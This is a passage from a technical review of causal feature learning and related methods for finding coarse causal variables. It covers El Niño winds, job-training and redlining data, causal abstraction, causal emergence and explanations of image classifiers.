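| El Niño | about 75% | about 25% |
| La Niña | about 85% | about 50% |

It is uncertain how many weeks in the "El Niño" state were strong El Niño weeks. Chalupka and colleagues give a figure of 25%, but they also write that over half the weeks in both states pass the strong threshold, and Chalupka repeats both conflicting claims in the thesis. The 25% figure is safer to use because it comes with an explicit formula and makes the weaker claim. By that figure, three out of four weeks in the "El Niño" state were not strong El Niño weeks, though most were at least mild.

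Precision also doesn't measure how many El Niño weeks fell outside the El Niño state. Almost no weeks in the warm-coast and cold-coast states passed the strong threshold, so the El Niño state probably contains most of the strong El Niño weeks. It is harder to tell how many mild El Niño weeks are in the warm-coast state.

Chalupka and colleagues also repeated the analysis with every number of states from 2 to 16. Two or three states were too few to pick out El Niño and La Niña precisely. Above four, precision stayed high and rose slowly. The rise by itself means little, because the measure takes the best group available and smaller groups tend to be purer. More interestingly, the best El Niño groups were nested, each lying inside the one before, so the algorithm kept dividing the same set of weeks rather than finding a different "El Niño" each time.

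In the shuffled data, no group contained a significant share of El Niño or La Niña weeks, whatever the number of states. CFL did better than plain clustering, which suggests that the wind data helped. This comparison matters because El Niño is such a large feature of the Pacific that almost any method of summarising the temperature maps might find it.

### Did the wind cause the temperature?

A relation between wind and temperature would pass all of these checks even if the wind had no effect on the sea. The sea also affects the wind, because warm water changes the air pressure above it. If that were the only effect, and El Niño always weakened the easterly winds, the El Niño state would still occur only in weeks with the westerly wind state, and its column in the table would look the same. In November 2026, the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) reported westerly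 wind anomalies and a Niño 3.4 reading of +2.5°C, and treated both as parts of one "coupled ocean-atmosphere system".

The timing makes this problem worse. The algorithm matched each week's wind with the same week's sea temperature, but the ocean is slow to warm, so much of the wind's effect should appear weeks or months later. The atmosphere reacts to the ocean faster. Same-week pairs therefore seem better suited to detecting the ocean's effect on the wind than the wind's effect on the ocean, which the study was looking for. Chalupka and colleagues say the delay is hard to choose because El Niño has no fixed period or duration, and that the climate experts they consulted thought zero was a reasonable place to start. They don't report results for any other delay.

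The seasons are another possible explanation. Chalupka and colleagues measure El Niño relative to the time of year, but they don't describe removing seasonal variation from the maps they gave the algorithm. Off the coast of South America, the sea is usually warmest around March and coldest around September. The trade winds north and south of the equator also strengthen at different times of year. The warm-coast and cold-coast states could therefore partly reflect the season, a confounder that affects both wind and water temperature. This would explain why easterly winds north of the equator go with a warm coast and those south of it with a cold one. If so, imposing the southern wind pattern in March would not cool the water to September temperatures.

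The study also has far fewer independent observations than maps. Each map covers seven days, so maps for consecutive days share six of them, and the 36 years contain only about 1,877 weeks that don't overlap. Even separate weeks are far from independent, since an El Niño lasts for months. With one event every three to seven years, the record covers only about 5 to 12 events. The estimate that a quarter of westerly weeks are El Niño weeks depends on so few events that a few unusual ones could change it a lot. Pairing each year's wind with another year's temperatures would be a better check than shuffling individual weeks, because it would keep the seasons and the slow changes from week to week and break only the link being studied.

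In the thesis, Chalupka describes the data as entirely observational, urges caution about causal conclusions, and acknowledges that it is not clear in advance whether "wind causes temperature" is a reasonable choice of direction. The case for that direction rests on outside knowledge, since climate experts regard these winds as drivers of sea temperature. CFL contributed a hypothesis about which wind patterns affect it.

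### Testing it in a climate model

Researchers can't change the winds over the Pacific, so Chalupka and colleagues propose using a detailed climate model. They would switch the simulated winds from the easterly to the westerly state and check whether El Niño becomes more likely. This would be an intervention in the sense CFL requires, at least on the simulated ocean.

A good version of this test would impose several different wind maps from each state. If two "westerly" maps had different effects, the state would be ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol, and a test with only one map would miss this. The simulations would also have to start in different seasons and run for months after the change, to account for season and delay. Current climate models seem able to do all of this, but no one appears to have published such a test in the ten years since the proposal.

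### Newer causal models of the climate

Other researchers have continued to look for high-level causal variables in climate data, mostly through causal representation learning. *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues, 2025) presents PICABU, an emulator (a fast machine-learning substitute for a climate model). PICABU learns hidden variables from temperature maps and a graph of which variables influence which others over time.

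PICABU assigns each point on the map to exactly one variable, so it divides the globe into regions, whereas CFL divides the collection of all maps into states. El Niño is therefore a high value of the variable for the equatorial east Pacific in PICABU, but a group of whole maps in CFL. PICABU also predicts each month from the previous five, so two regions can influence each other without creating a loop in the graph.

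Hickman and colleagues trained PICABU on 800 years of monthly temperatures from NorESM2, a Norwegian climate model, run without human greenhouse gas emissions. In PICABU's 50-year runs, the Niño 3.4 index had a standard deviation of 1.05, compared with 0.93 in NorESM2, and roughly followed NorESM2's three-year cycle.

This is good evidence that PICABU imitates El Niño, but weaker evidence that its causal graph is right. When Hickman and colleagues removed a constraint needed to identify the causal variables, the standard deviation was .99, slightly closer to the true value, although the rhythm matched less well. They could check the graph only on artificial data with known connections, and there PICABU recovered the connections accurately.

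Hickman and colleagues also tried an intervention. For an unusually warm period around November 1851 in the simulation, they raised only the value of the El Niño variable. PICABU then predicted even higher temperatures around the world for the next month. Because they made the change inside the emulator, the result shows only what its learned graph implies. Making a similar change in NorESM2, which is also a computer program, would have shown whether the graph was correct, but they don't report doing this.

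A follow-up, *Learning Hierarchical Causal Representations of the Effects of Forcings on Temperature* (2026), adds greenhouse gases and air pollution. Its model has 48 regional variables and one global variable for the effect of carbon dioxide and methane. The researchers trained the model on the historical period and two scenarios with lower emissions, then tested it on a scenario with higher ones. The model predicted the stronger warming, though it overestimated the trend, and it reproduced El Niño's cycle of about 2.5 to 5 years. In the model's simulations, holding the two gases at their 2015 levels removed most of the long-term warming. Extra soot over East Asia warmed the region and extra sulphur dioxide cooled it, as expected from physics.

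The global variable is not much of a discovery, however, because training rewards it for matching the global average temperature. The researchers also acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to separate the effects of carbon dioxide and methane, and that nobody has a true causal graph of the atmosphere to compare theirs with.

*Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (Yao, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly observational data alone can mislead an emulator. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature have risen together in the historical record, so an emulator can use one as a stand-in for the other. It then predicts the past very well but goes wrong when asked what would happen if only one of them changed. Ordinary tests don't reveal the mistake, because the two also rise together in the test data.

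Their remedy, ReRoute, fixes the network's carbon dioxide input and adds the gas's immediate effect on the atmosphere through a separate formula from known physics. The network learns only what happens afterwards. Yao and colleagues compared the predictions with simulations in which carbon dioxide had changed independently, and ReRoute reduced the overall error by 18% to 32% in the most difficult cases. This is close to the kind of test that the El Niño study lacks. But ReRoute starts with a variable already accepted as a cause and a formula for its effect, whereas CFL has to find the variable in the wind patterns first.

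### Job training

Huang and colleagues, who extended the Causal Coarsening Theorem to continuous outcomes, also applied CFL to three American social datasets. They were motivated partly by a dispute about discrimination, over whether race or gender can cause how people are treated if it is made up of many lower-level features. Their applications don't settle this, because the datasets already include age, gender and racial composition as variables. CFL uses these variables to group people or neighbourhoods, and doesn't have to construct race or gender from lower-level features.

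The most promising result comes from the National Supported Work programme, which randomly assigned people to job training. The inputs were age, years of education and whether a person received the training, and the outcome was the change in income. With two groups, CFL put mostly younger, trained people in one and mostly older, untrained people in the other. Education affected the grouping only when there were three or four groups.

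Many untrained people under 20 also fell into the group with the trained ones. Huang and colleagues infer that training made little difference to the youngest participants, since their incomes changed in similar ways with or without it. Older participants tended to fall into different groups depending on whether they were trained, which suggests that training did affect them.

A standard regression found a similar pattern. Among people no older than average, the estimated effect of training was a loss of about $410, which could easily be due to chance (p = .58). Among older people, it was a gain of about $2,480. The effects differ by $2,889, with a standard error of $1,126 (p = .01), so the data are compatible with a difference from roughly $700 to $5,100. Huang and colleagues do not state how many participants they analysed.

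CFL's contribution here was to point to age as a characteristic to examine. This study had only two possible characteristics, and an economist would probably have tried a split by age anyway, but such help could be useful in a study with hundreds. The regression used the same participants as the clustering, so it doesn't confirm the pattern on new data. It also split them at the average age, although the groups had indicated a turning point at around 20. Because k-means has to return the requested number of groups, two people can share a group without having the same expected outcome.

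Huang and colleagues stress that this use of CFL depends on random assignment. If young people with good job prospects had tended to avoid the training, untrained young people might have earned as much as trained ones even if the training worked. CFL would then have put the trained and untrained in one group, and the training would have looked useless for the young.

### Newspaper subscriptions

The voting data come from an experiment that gave some of its 3,347 participants a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, which is more liberal, or the *Washington Times*, which is more conservative. The outcome was an index of political views, with higher values meaning more conservative. Huang and colleagues left the subscriptions out of the clustering and used CFL to compress everything else, including age, gender, voting history and party preference, into 3 to 12 groups. They then estimated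 the effect of each newspaper using these groups in place of the original variables.

| Number of groups | Effect of the *Post* | p | Effect of the *Times* | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −.073 | .12 | .011 | .81 |
| 4 | −.074 | .12 | .001 | .99 |
| 6 | −.068 | .15 | −.002 | .96 |
| 8 | −.068 | .15 | .009 | .85 |
| 12 | −.065 | .17 | .002 | .97 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that each newspaper moved readers towards its own politics, whereas the original study had found a liberal shift for both. The table doesn't support a conclusion about the *Times*, because the estimates for that paper are much smaller than their standard error of about .047 and the sign reverses with six groups. The estimates for the *Post* are steadier, but none is statistically significant either.

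The stability of the *Post* estimates is also weak evidence that CFL kept the right information. The experimenters assigned subscriptions at random, so the groups of readers were already comparable on average, and even a meaningless way of grouping the participants should give roughly the same effect.

In a study without random assignment, the grouping matters much more. Huang and colleagues offer a proof that it is safe there too: if the original variables remove all confounding, CFL's groups will as well. But the proof treats people with the same observed outcomes as if they would also respond in the same way to treatment, and this doesn't follow. Suppose a training course raises everyone's chance of finding a job by 40 percentage points:

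| | Share who take the course | Chance of a job without it | Chance of a job with it | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 50% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Type 2 | 75% | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Both types have the same observed rate, so CFL would merge them. If they are equally common, 54% of people in the merged group who took the course have jobs, compared with about 17% of those who didn't. The apparent effect is 37 percentage points instead of 40, because people with poorer prospects took the course more often. The error is small in this example, and an exact match is rare for the same reason as exceptions to the Causal Coarsening Theorem. But the proof allows for no exceptions, and an algorithm that merges similar rates will encounter near-matches much more often.

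### Redlining

The third data set concerns redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to whole neighbourhoods, often because of the residents' race. A federal agency graded neighbourhoods by lending risk in the 1930s, and researchers have turned those grades into a score for each modern census tract. Huang and colleagues counted a tract as treated if its score rose between the 2010 and 2020 versions, as it did in 487 of 11,348 tracts.

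This probably doesn't measure a change in redlining. The grades are about ninety years old, so a score that rose after 2010 most likely rose because the Census Bureau had redrawn the tract's boundaries.

Because the scores were not assigned at random, Huang and colleagues first matched treated tracts with similar untreated ones, which left 964 tracts. In this sample, a higher score was associated with a rise of 0.28 percentage points in the poverty rate (standard error 1.28) and a fall of $22,599 in the median house value (standard error $14,928). Neither result is statistically significant, and both come from the matching, before CFL was applied.

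CFL then grouped the matched tracts by their predicted outcomes. Treated and untreated tracts remained balanced within each group, as one would expect if the treatment had little effect. The groups differed in some of the tracts' other characteristics. These differences help describe where poverty and house prices changed, but they don't provide an estimate of how redlining affected them.

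## How coarse should the variables be?

By definition, CFL puts two states in the same group only if their effects are exactly equal. Kinney and Watson argue that this rule keeps apart some states that people would want to merge, and merges others that they would want to keep apart. They illustrate both problems with a made-up table of how smoking affects the age at which people die. Each row gives the probabilities after an intervention that fixes what a person smokes:

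| Smokes | Dies before 50 | Dies at 50 to 69 | Dies at 70 to 89 | Dies at 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | .026 | .25 | .698 | .026 |
| Another brand | .024 | .25 | .702 | .024 |
| Nothing | .001 | .05 | .948 | .001 |

CFL separates Marlboro smokers from other smokers because of the difference between .026 and .024. This difference is trivial for most purposes, and "smoker" and "non-smoker" would be enough. CFL also merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later, because the two are equally likely whatever the person smokes, but few people would want to use the combined category.

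The first objection applies more to CFL's definition than to its algorithms, which merge groups with similar estimated effects. A study would need about 96,000 smokers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between .026 and .024 at the 5% significance level. But CFL's theory has no rule for how similar the effects must be, so the user has to decide which differences are trivial.

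As for the second objection, merging the two ages of death loses no information about what smoking does. Half of the deaths in the merged category come before 50 whatever the person smokes, so halving the category's total probability gives the probability of each age of death. But the category is a poor record of what happened to a particular person, and effect variables are often used to record that.

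### Grouping by what an agent wants

Kinney and Watson propose pragmatic causal feature learning (PCFL), which adds a utility function u(c, e). This gives a number for how much some agent values each combination of a cause c and an effect e. The expected utility of setting the cause to c is

Σₑ u(c, e) · P(e | do(c))

PCFL puts two causes in the same group if both have the highest expected utility available, or if neither does. It puts two effects in the same group if the agent values them equally whatever the cause.

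The agent in the smoking example enjoys smoking, especially Marlboro, but also wants a long life. Not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, compared with 1,772 for Marlboro and 1,729 for other brands. The two kinds of smoking therefore merge. Dying before 50 and dying at 90 or later stay separate, because the agent values them at roughly −1,000 and 2,100.

These are the groups Kinney and Watson wanted, but the two kinds of smoking merge because neither is the best choice, and not because their effects are similar. The difference matters in other cases. Suppose a patient can choose between four headache treatments and values relief at 100 points. The cost of each treatment, in the same points, includes its price and side effects:

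| Treatment | Chance of relief | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .80 | 5 | 75 |
| B | .80 | 30 | 50 |
| C | .78 | 3 | 75 |
| D | .30 | 0 | 30 |

Three rules for grouping the treatments give three different answers:

| Rule | Groups |
|---|---|
| Exactly equal chance of relief | A and B; C; D |
| Chance of relief within .05 | A, B and C; D |
| Best expected utility or not | A and C; B and D |

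The exact rule separates C from A and B because of a two-percentage-point difference. The approximate rule gives the most natural description of what the treatments do. The patient can use the utility rule to decide what to take, but it groups B with D even though B works more than twice as often. If the pharmacy runs out of A and C, the variable doesn't help the patient choose between B and D.

Kinney and Watson's algorithm is less drastic than their definition, because it clusters causes by their estimated expected utility. With enough clusters, it would separate B from D. They tested it on 10,000 samples from a simulated system in which the cause and the effect can each be −2, −1, 1 or 2. CFL merged causes −1 and 1 because they predict the same effects. PCFL kept these apart because their expected utilities are 4.5 and 7.5. It merged causes −2 and 2, which both have an expected utility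 of 2.25. Each algorithm found the groups that its definition implies, so the simulation doesn't show which groups are more useful.

They also adapted the proof of the Causal Coarsening Theorem to PCFL's causes, so the earlier doubts about near-violations apply here too. PCFL needs no such theorem for its effects, because the utility function directly determines how they are grouped.

For the El Niño data, Kinney and Watson invented an agent who wants the sea to be 26°C. The agent's utility is about 3 at that temperature and close to −1 more than about 0.3°C away from it, so water at 27°C is almost as bad as water at 30°C. They asked for four groups of winds, as Chalupka and colleagues had done, but PCFL found only one distinctive pattern, an extreme version of the westerly winds that go with El Niño. They conclude that this agent strongly dislikes El Niño and cares little about other weather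 patterns. An agent who preferred another temperature might well get different groups from the same data.

Kinney and Watson consider the objection that such a method discovers nothing about the climate and merely "regurgitates the interests of an arbitrary agent". They reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals, including the discovery of which high-level states matter. The objection seems right about PCFL's effect groups, which would be the same even if the winds had no influence. It applies less to the cause groups, because the utility function in the El Niño study contains no information about wind, so the algorithm had to learn from the data which winds go with temperatures the agent dislikes.

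CFL can also take a researcher's interests into account through the choice of effect. Someone who cares only about death before 70 can reduce the smoking table to three probabilities: .276 for Marlboro, .274 for other brands and .051 for non-smokers. This keeps the facts about smoking separate from anyone's opinion of them. But the probabilities for Marlboro and other brands still aren't equal, so the researcher also needs a way to tolerate small differences.

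### Approximate causal abstraction

Eberhardt later helped develop a theory of such tolerance. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) begins with an exact relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. In its El Niño example, the detailed model M_L calculates a sea temperature map from a wind map w and background conditions u. The simple model M_H predicts a temperature state from a wind state c. A function τ translates maps into states.

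The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if two routes always lead to the same answer. One route sets the wind map, calculates the temperature map and translates the result into a state. The other translates the wind map first and then uses the simple model:

τ(M_L(u, man(w))) = M_H(u′, do(c))

Here c is the wind state that contains w, and u′ is the simple model's version of the background conditions. The equation has to hold for every allowed manipulation, so two wind maps in the same state can't lead to different temperature states under the same background conditions. This requirement extends CFL's ban on ambiguous manipulations to whole models, and researchers now also use it to test explanations of what happens inside neural networks.

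To allow for error, Beckers and colleagues measure the distance between the two answers and take its largest value over all manipulations and background conditions. If that value is at most α, the simple model is an α-approximate abstraction, and setting α = 0 gives the exact definition. They write that the El Niño model only approximated its underlying system, and they expect the same of high-level scientific models in general.

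Judging a model by its worst case can be too strict. One way to set a room to 70°F is to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, but nobody heats a room like that. Beckers and colleagues offer another version of the error, which weights each low-level manipulation by how likely it is to be the one used. A heater with a fan, for example, will probably spread the warmth fairly evenly. The resulting error applies only to that way of heating the room, just as an average effect of total cholesterol would apply only to a particular mix of drugs.

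The user also chooses the distance measure. A researcher who doesn't care about one of the variables can give it no weight, so the researcher's interests still play a role, though a more limited one than with a utility function. Small errors can also grow when detailed predictions are converted into coarser variables. If a detailed model predicts that a stretch of sea is 0.49°C above normal when it is really 0.51°C above, it is almost right about the temperature but wrong about whether the sea has passed the official El Niño threshold.

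Unlike exact equality, closeness doesn't determine a unique grouping of states. Suppose three treatments work with probabilities .70, .74 and .78, and the tolerance is .05. The middle one could be grouped with either of the others, but all three can't be grouped together because the first and last differ by .08. Which grouping results may depend on how the clustering algorithm was initialized.

Huang and colleagues use a looser rule that compares only averages over large parts of a group. To apply their network theorem, they treat each cause state and effect state as a point, with P(y | x) as the strength of the link between x and y. The theorem then guarantees a grouping that satisfies the rule. The limit on the number of groups depends on the tolerance but not on the number of states.

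This guarantee is weak when the effect has thousands of possible states. The average probability over a large set of them is tiny, so two such averages will be close under almost any grouping. For a yes-or-no effect, we can get a stronger guarantee without network theory by cutting the range of probabilities into ten equal bands, so that no two probabilities in a group differ by more than .1.

The proof also has a gap. The theorem applies only if the links between any two large sets of points are of roughly average strength, but this network has no links between one cause and another. An older theorem by Endre Szemerédi, which doesn't need this condition, could probably fill the gap.

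### The causal information bottleneck

A fixed tolerance treats a distinction as worth keeping or not, regardless of how much detail it adds. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, weigh the two against each other. They compress a cause X into a simpler variable T by minimising

I(X; T) − β · I_c(Y | do(T))

The first term is the number of bits of information that T keeps about X. The second measures control, meaning how much setting T reduces uncertainty about the effect Y on average. The number β sets how much detail T should keep for the sake of control. At β = 0, the best T is a constant, which keeps no information about X. As β grows, the best T keeps finer distinctions, as long as they change the effect. It would distinguish Marlboro from other brands only at a very high β.

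When T merges several states of X, the method defines do(T) as a weighted average of their effects. Simoes and colleagues start by giving every state equal weight.

They prove that CFL's causal partition is a special case. When only control matters and T has exactly as many values as the causal partition has cells, the best T is the causal partition. The proof relies on the fact that mixing different distributions adds uncertainty. If one treatment works with probability .9 and another with probability .1, the uncertainty about the outcome is about .47 bits for either one, but one bit for an even mixture of the two. Merging treatments with the same effect adds none. Any other T with the same number of values must merge treatments with different effects, so it gives less control.

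The proof requires knowing the number of cells in advance. If T has more values than there are cells, the causal partition is still among the best solutions, but a partition that splits one of its cells is just as good. A high but finite β should discourage such splits, because they use more bits without adding control.

Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three small simulations. The most complex models how mutations at four positions in a mouse gene affect body mass. Mutations at the first two positions each have a small effect, and together they have a much larger one. A third mutation partly protects against this combination but does nothing otherwise, and the fourth has no effect. The mouse's strain, laboratory or wild, influences both its body mass and which mutations it has. When they asked for four groups and full control, the method sorted the 16 combinations of mutations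 correctly in 95% of runs. The ordinary information bottleneck, which uses prediction instead of control, failed when there was confounding.

In these tests, the algorithm had access to every mouse's strain and could correct for it. If the available data couldn't determine the effects of interventions, the method would need experiments, as CFL does.

### Merging states with very different effects

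Both approaches aim to keep merged states reasonably similar. Xia and Bareinboim drop this aim because researchers may want to use categories that have nothing to do with the effect. In their example, an analyst sorts three insurance plans by price. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% under plan 2.

CFL would group plan 1 with plan 3 and leave plan 2 on its own, which doesn't match the analyst's categories. Xia and Bareinboim keep "cheap" and "expensive" and build what they call a projected abstraction. Their model keeps the price, and which cheap plan it was becomes one of the model's sources of randomness.

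Two companies sell these plans. Four out of five cheap plans sold by the first company are plan 1, while four out of five sold by the second are plan 2. As long as the companies keep selling them in these proportions, a claim on a cheap plan succeeds 74% of the time at the first company and 26% at the second. If both have the same number of customers, the overall success rate is 50%.

These numbers are useful for predicting what will happen if more people buy cheap plans in the same market. But they would be wrong if a regulator banned plan 1, since every cheap plan would then succeed 10% of the time. The analyst's model can't predict this because it no longer distinguishes plan 1 from other cheap plans.

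### Can a coarser description contain more causal information?

In all of these methods, merging states at best preserves all the information about their effects. Hoel (2016) argues that a coarse model of a system can be more informative about causes than a complete one. Hoel calls this causal emergence, and in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective compares it to the error correction that lets a phone work over a noisy channel.

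The original theory measures effective information, which is the number of bits the current state provides about the next one if an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often. One of Hoel's examples has eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with equal probability, and the eighth always leads to itself, so the effective information is just over half a bit. Merging the first seven into one state leaves two states that each lead only to themselves, which raises the effective information to one bit.

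The increase comes from a change in the experiments. The experimenter sets the system to the eighth state one time in eight when the description has eight states, but half the time when it has two. Using the same proportions in the detailed description, half for the eighth state and a fourteenth for each of the others, would also give exactly one bit.

Chalupka and colleagues had dismissed an early version of the theory as a heuristic in which the distinction between observing and intervening is "entirely lost". This seems unfair, since the measure is defined by interventions. The theory assumes that no unobserved variables are involved, in which case observing and intervening give the same probabilities.

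Eberhardt and Lee make a better case in *Causal Emergence*. They accept that Hoel's probabilities describe interventions, but object to giving every state equal weight. On Hoel's theory, the effect of setting a thermostat to 80°F is an average over every arrangement of gas particles with that temperature, including very uneven ones. If two low-level states belong to the same high-level state, and one kills an animal while the other leaves it alive, the average effect is halfway between a dead animal and a living one.

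They also look for cases in which the theory merges states with different effects. One has three states, and each row gives the probabilities of the next state:

| Current state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .7 | .1 | .2 |
| 2 | .4 | .5 | .1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The effective information rises from .6787 bits with three states to .6788 after merging states 1 and 2, so under the theory they should be merged. But the probability of moving to state 3 is .2 from state 1 and .1 from state 2, which makes the merged state ambiguous.

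Eberhardt and Lee then change the first row to .8, .1 and .1. Both states now move to state 3 with the same probability, so CFL would merge them for anyone interested only in whether the system reaches state 3. But effective information is now higher with the states kept apart, whereas in the original example it was higher with them merged, even though their probabilities of moving to state 3 differed.

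Whether a higher level "emerges" can also depend on how often someone takes a measurement. In another three-state system, effective information is higher with two of the states merged if we look one step ahead, but higher with all three kept separate if we look two steps ahead. The theory then no longer selects the merged description, even though it still gives correct probabilities for its two states after two steps.

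In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) concedes that the theory should not depend on the assumptions behind effective information. In the new version, a coarse description adds to the detailed one instead of replacing it, and several levels can contribute at once. Hoel also discards coarse descriptions that are inconsistent with how the underlying states behave. This check would presumably rule out the merger in the table above but allow it after the change to the first row, which brings the theory closer to CFL.

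The new score is determinism plus specificity minus 1. Determinism measures how certain the next state is, given the current one, and specificity measures how evenly the possible next states occur overall. The score equals effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and each state leads with equal probability to any state in its own block. Merging each block into a single state leaves the effective information at one bit, so there is no emergence under the old theory. The merge raises the new score from 1/3 to 1.

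Hoel presents a similar system as evidence that the old measure missed real cases. But both descriptions contain the same one bit, and the score rises only because log₂ n falls from 3 to 1. Hoel still recommends equal weights, but argues that the theory no longer depends on them, because coarse descriptions can score higher even when both levels use the observed frequencies. With those frequencies, though, merging states can never increase the number of bits, so any rise in the score must come from dividing by log₂ n. It may still be useful to know that a short description captures as much as a long one, but CFL already offers that kind of compression.

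In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the method to every possible grouping of a system's states (4,140 groupings for eight states). They keep a grouping only if it scores higher than all the finer ones it could come from. In an example with five states, this leaves five of the 52 groupings. The one that contributes most separates a source state, two states that form a cycle, and two states that the system never leaves. The method starts from a complete table of transition probabilities, so it can't help a researcher who has only observational data and suspects an unmeasured confounder.

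## What causes a classifier's output?

CFL needs experiments because a neuron or a person can respond to things outside the image. A trained image classifier computes its label or score from the image alone, so anyone who can run it can measure the effect of any image directly. We can therefore treat its output as the behaviour T and apply CFL's definitions to it.

### The derivation

As before, H stands for the hidden state of the world that produced the image, such as the place where someone took a photo.

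1. The classifier receives nothing except the image. Once the image is fixed, the hidden state makes no difference to the output, so P(T | i, h) = P(T | i) for every h.
2. The effect of setting the image to i is P(T | man(i)) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) · P(h). By the first step, this equals P(T | i) · Σₕ P(h), and since the probabilities of the hidden states sum to 1, P(T | man(i)) = P(T | i).
3. Two images therefore have the same effect on the output exactly when they predict the same output.

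Nothing confounds an image's pixels and the classifier's output, so the observational and causal partitions coincide. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) reach this conclusion in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, where they consider using CFL to explain classifiers and decide against it. Each causal cell contains only one observational cell, so the spurious correlate S is constant. The Causal Coarsening Theorem holds here without exceptions, but it is unnecessary because running the classifier on an image is already an experiment.

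*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) adds that feeding an image to a model is the same as conditioning on that image only if the image could occur in the data. A photo of a purple wolf may have zero probability in the data, but the classifier still returns an output for it, and that output is the result of an intervention.

The first step can also fail. For example, if a medical classifier received the patient's age along with an X-ray, age would influence both the X-ray and the output, confounding them. Treating the X-ray and the age together as the micro-variable solves this problem.

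### Why the answer is only the label

A made-up classifier labels black-and-white images of three pixels by three. It gives 1 point if the first pixel is black, 2 if the second is, 4 if the third is, and so on, doubling up to 256 for the ninth. It labels the image "yes" if the total is at least 256.

No two of the 512 images have the same total, so if T is the exact score, every image has its own cell and the causal partition is as detailed as the raw data. Scores from a real network can come close to this because they have many decimal places. If T is the label, there are two cells of 256 images each, which are the classifier's decision regions for "yes" and "no". Taken literally, CFL's definition then implies that an image got the label "yes" because it is one of the images that get the label "yes".

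A better explanation in this case is that the label is "yes" exactly when the ninth pixel is black, because the first eight pixels are worth at most 255 points together. But the definition supplies only the cell, not this description of it. If we lower the threshold to 200, another 56 images join the "yes" cell, and no single pixel describes it any more.

In the bars example, the causal partition was informative because it removed the vertical bars, which looked relevant in the observational data. A classifier has no such features to remove, so an explanation of its output has to be informative in some other way.

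### Where an explanation can come from

One option is to look for the smallest change to the input that alters the output, as the manipulator function does. This works very well for the toy classifier, where changing the ninth pixel always reverses the label and the pattern is obvious after a few examples. Sani and colleagues object that, for a real network, the manipulator would return a slightly different picture without a description of what had changed. In a photo of an oriole, for example, it might alter pixels that don't correspond to any part of a bird's anatomy.

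The experiments with digits avoided some of these meaningless edits by asking people to judge the edited images. That correction isn't available here, because the system under study is the classifier itself. A barely visible edit that reverses the classifier's output is a real cause of that output, even if it is useless as an explanation.

A second option is to explain more than the label. Suppose a network has two internal units, one active when there is snow and one active when there are pointed ears, and its output is "wolf" if either is active. Grouping images by the state of both units gives four cells instead of the two given by the labels, and separates photos labelled "wolf" because of the snow from those labelled "wolf" because of the ears. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers who study the inner workings of networks usually use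 "feature" in this sense, for any meaningful piece of information in a model's activations. But a real network has thousands of activations with continuous values, so grouping images by their exact activations gives cells that shrink towards single images again. These cells can also contain images that people don't recognise, as the experiments on metamers showed.

The two-unit network also shows a weakness of small edits. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) asks for a set of edits that together reveal every relevant feature, with each edit ideally changing a single concept. But if a photo has both snow and pointed ears, no edit to a single concept would reverse the output, because the remaining feature is enough to produce it.

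The remaining option is to describe the cells with features that people already understand, such as snow, ears or wing shape. This gives the most readable answers, but it reintroduces confounding.

### Wolves and snow

Suppose a classifier outputs "wolf" exactly when a photo contains snow. Half the photos show wolves and half show dogs. Snow appears in 90% of the wolf photos and 10% of the dog photos.

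| Photo | Share of photos | Correct label | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf with snow | 45% | Wolf | Wolf |
| Wolf without snow | 5% | Wolf | Dog |
| Dog with snow | 5% | Dog | Wolf |
| Dog without snow | 45% | Dog | Dog |

The classifier is right 90% of the time. It outputs "wolf" for 90% of wolf photos and 10% of dog photos, so the animal in a photo predicts the output well. Someone with only these figures might conclude that the classifier recognises wolves.

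Now replace the animal in each photo and leave the background alone. Half of all the photos contain snow, so

P(output = "wolf" | do(animal = wolf)) = (1 × .5) + (0 × .5) = .5

and the result for do(animal = dog) is the same. Swapping the animal never changes the output, while adding or removing snow always does.

This is consistent with the derivation. The whole image has no confounder, but the animal is only one part of the image, and the rest also influences the output. The photo's location affects which animal is in it and whether there is snow, so location is a common cause of the animal and the output. In the published version of their paper (2025), Sani and colleagues make the general point that many causal methods for explaining models assume no unmeasured confounding, and that this assumption fails once the explanation uses high-level features.

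The same problem arises with text. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for features that often accompany a certain output, but doesn't treat this as proof that the classifier uses them. It removes the feature from the text, checks that the meaning is preserved, and measures how far the probability of that output falls. The distinction between accompanying an output and causing it can also matter in practice. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares an interventional and an observational ranking of the features in a model of loan defaults. Changing the top features in the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than changing the top features in the observational one.

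### Causes of the label and causes of the output

Snow causes the classifier's output but is only a spurious correlate of the correct label. CFL can express this only if the label is someone's judgement of the photo. The animal's actual species can't be the effect, because repainting a photo doesn't change which animal was photographed.

(Snow is not the variable S from CFL's definition, either. If annotators judge only from the photo, as they did with the handwritten digits, S is constant for their labels as well. Snow would contribute to S if the annotators also knew where the photo came from and used this to decide unclear cases.)

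We can now compare the causal partitions for the two effects. The partition for the label puts both kinds of wolf photo together and both kinds of dog photo together. The partition for the output instead puts the two kinds of snow photo together. They disagree in two ways:

- The output separates photos that the label treats as the same, such as wolves with and without snow. The classifier therefore depends on something irrelevant.
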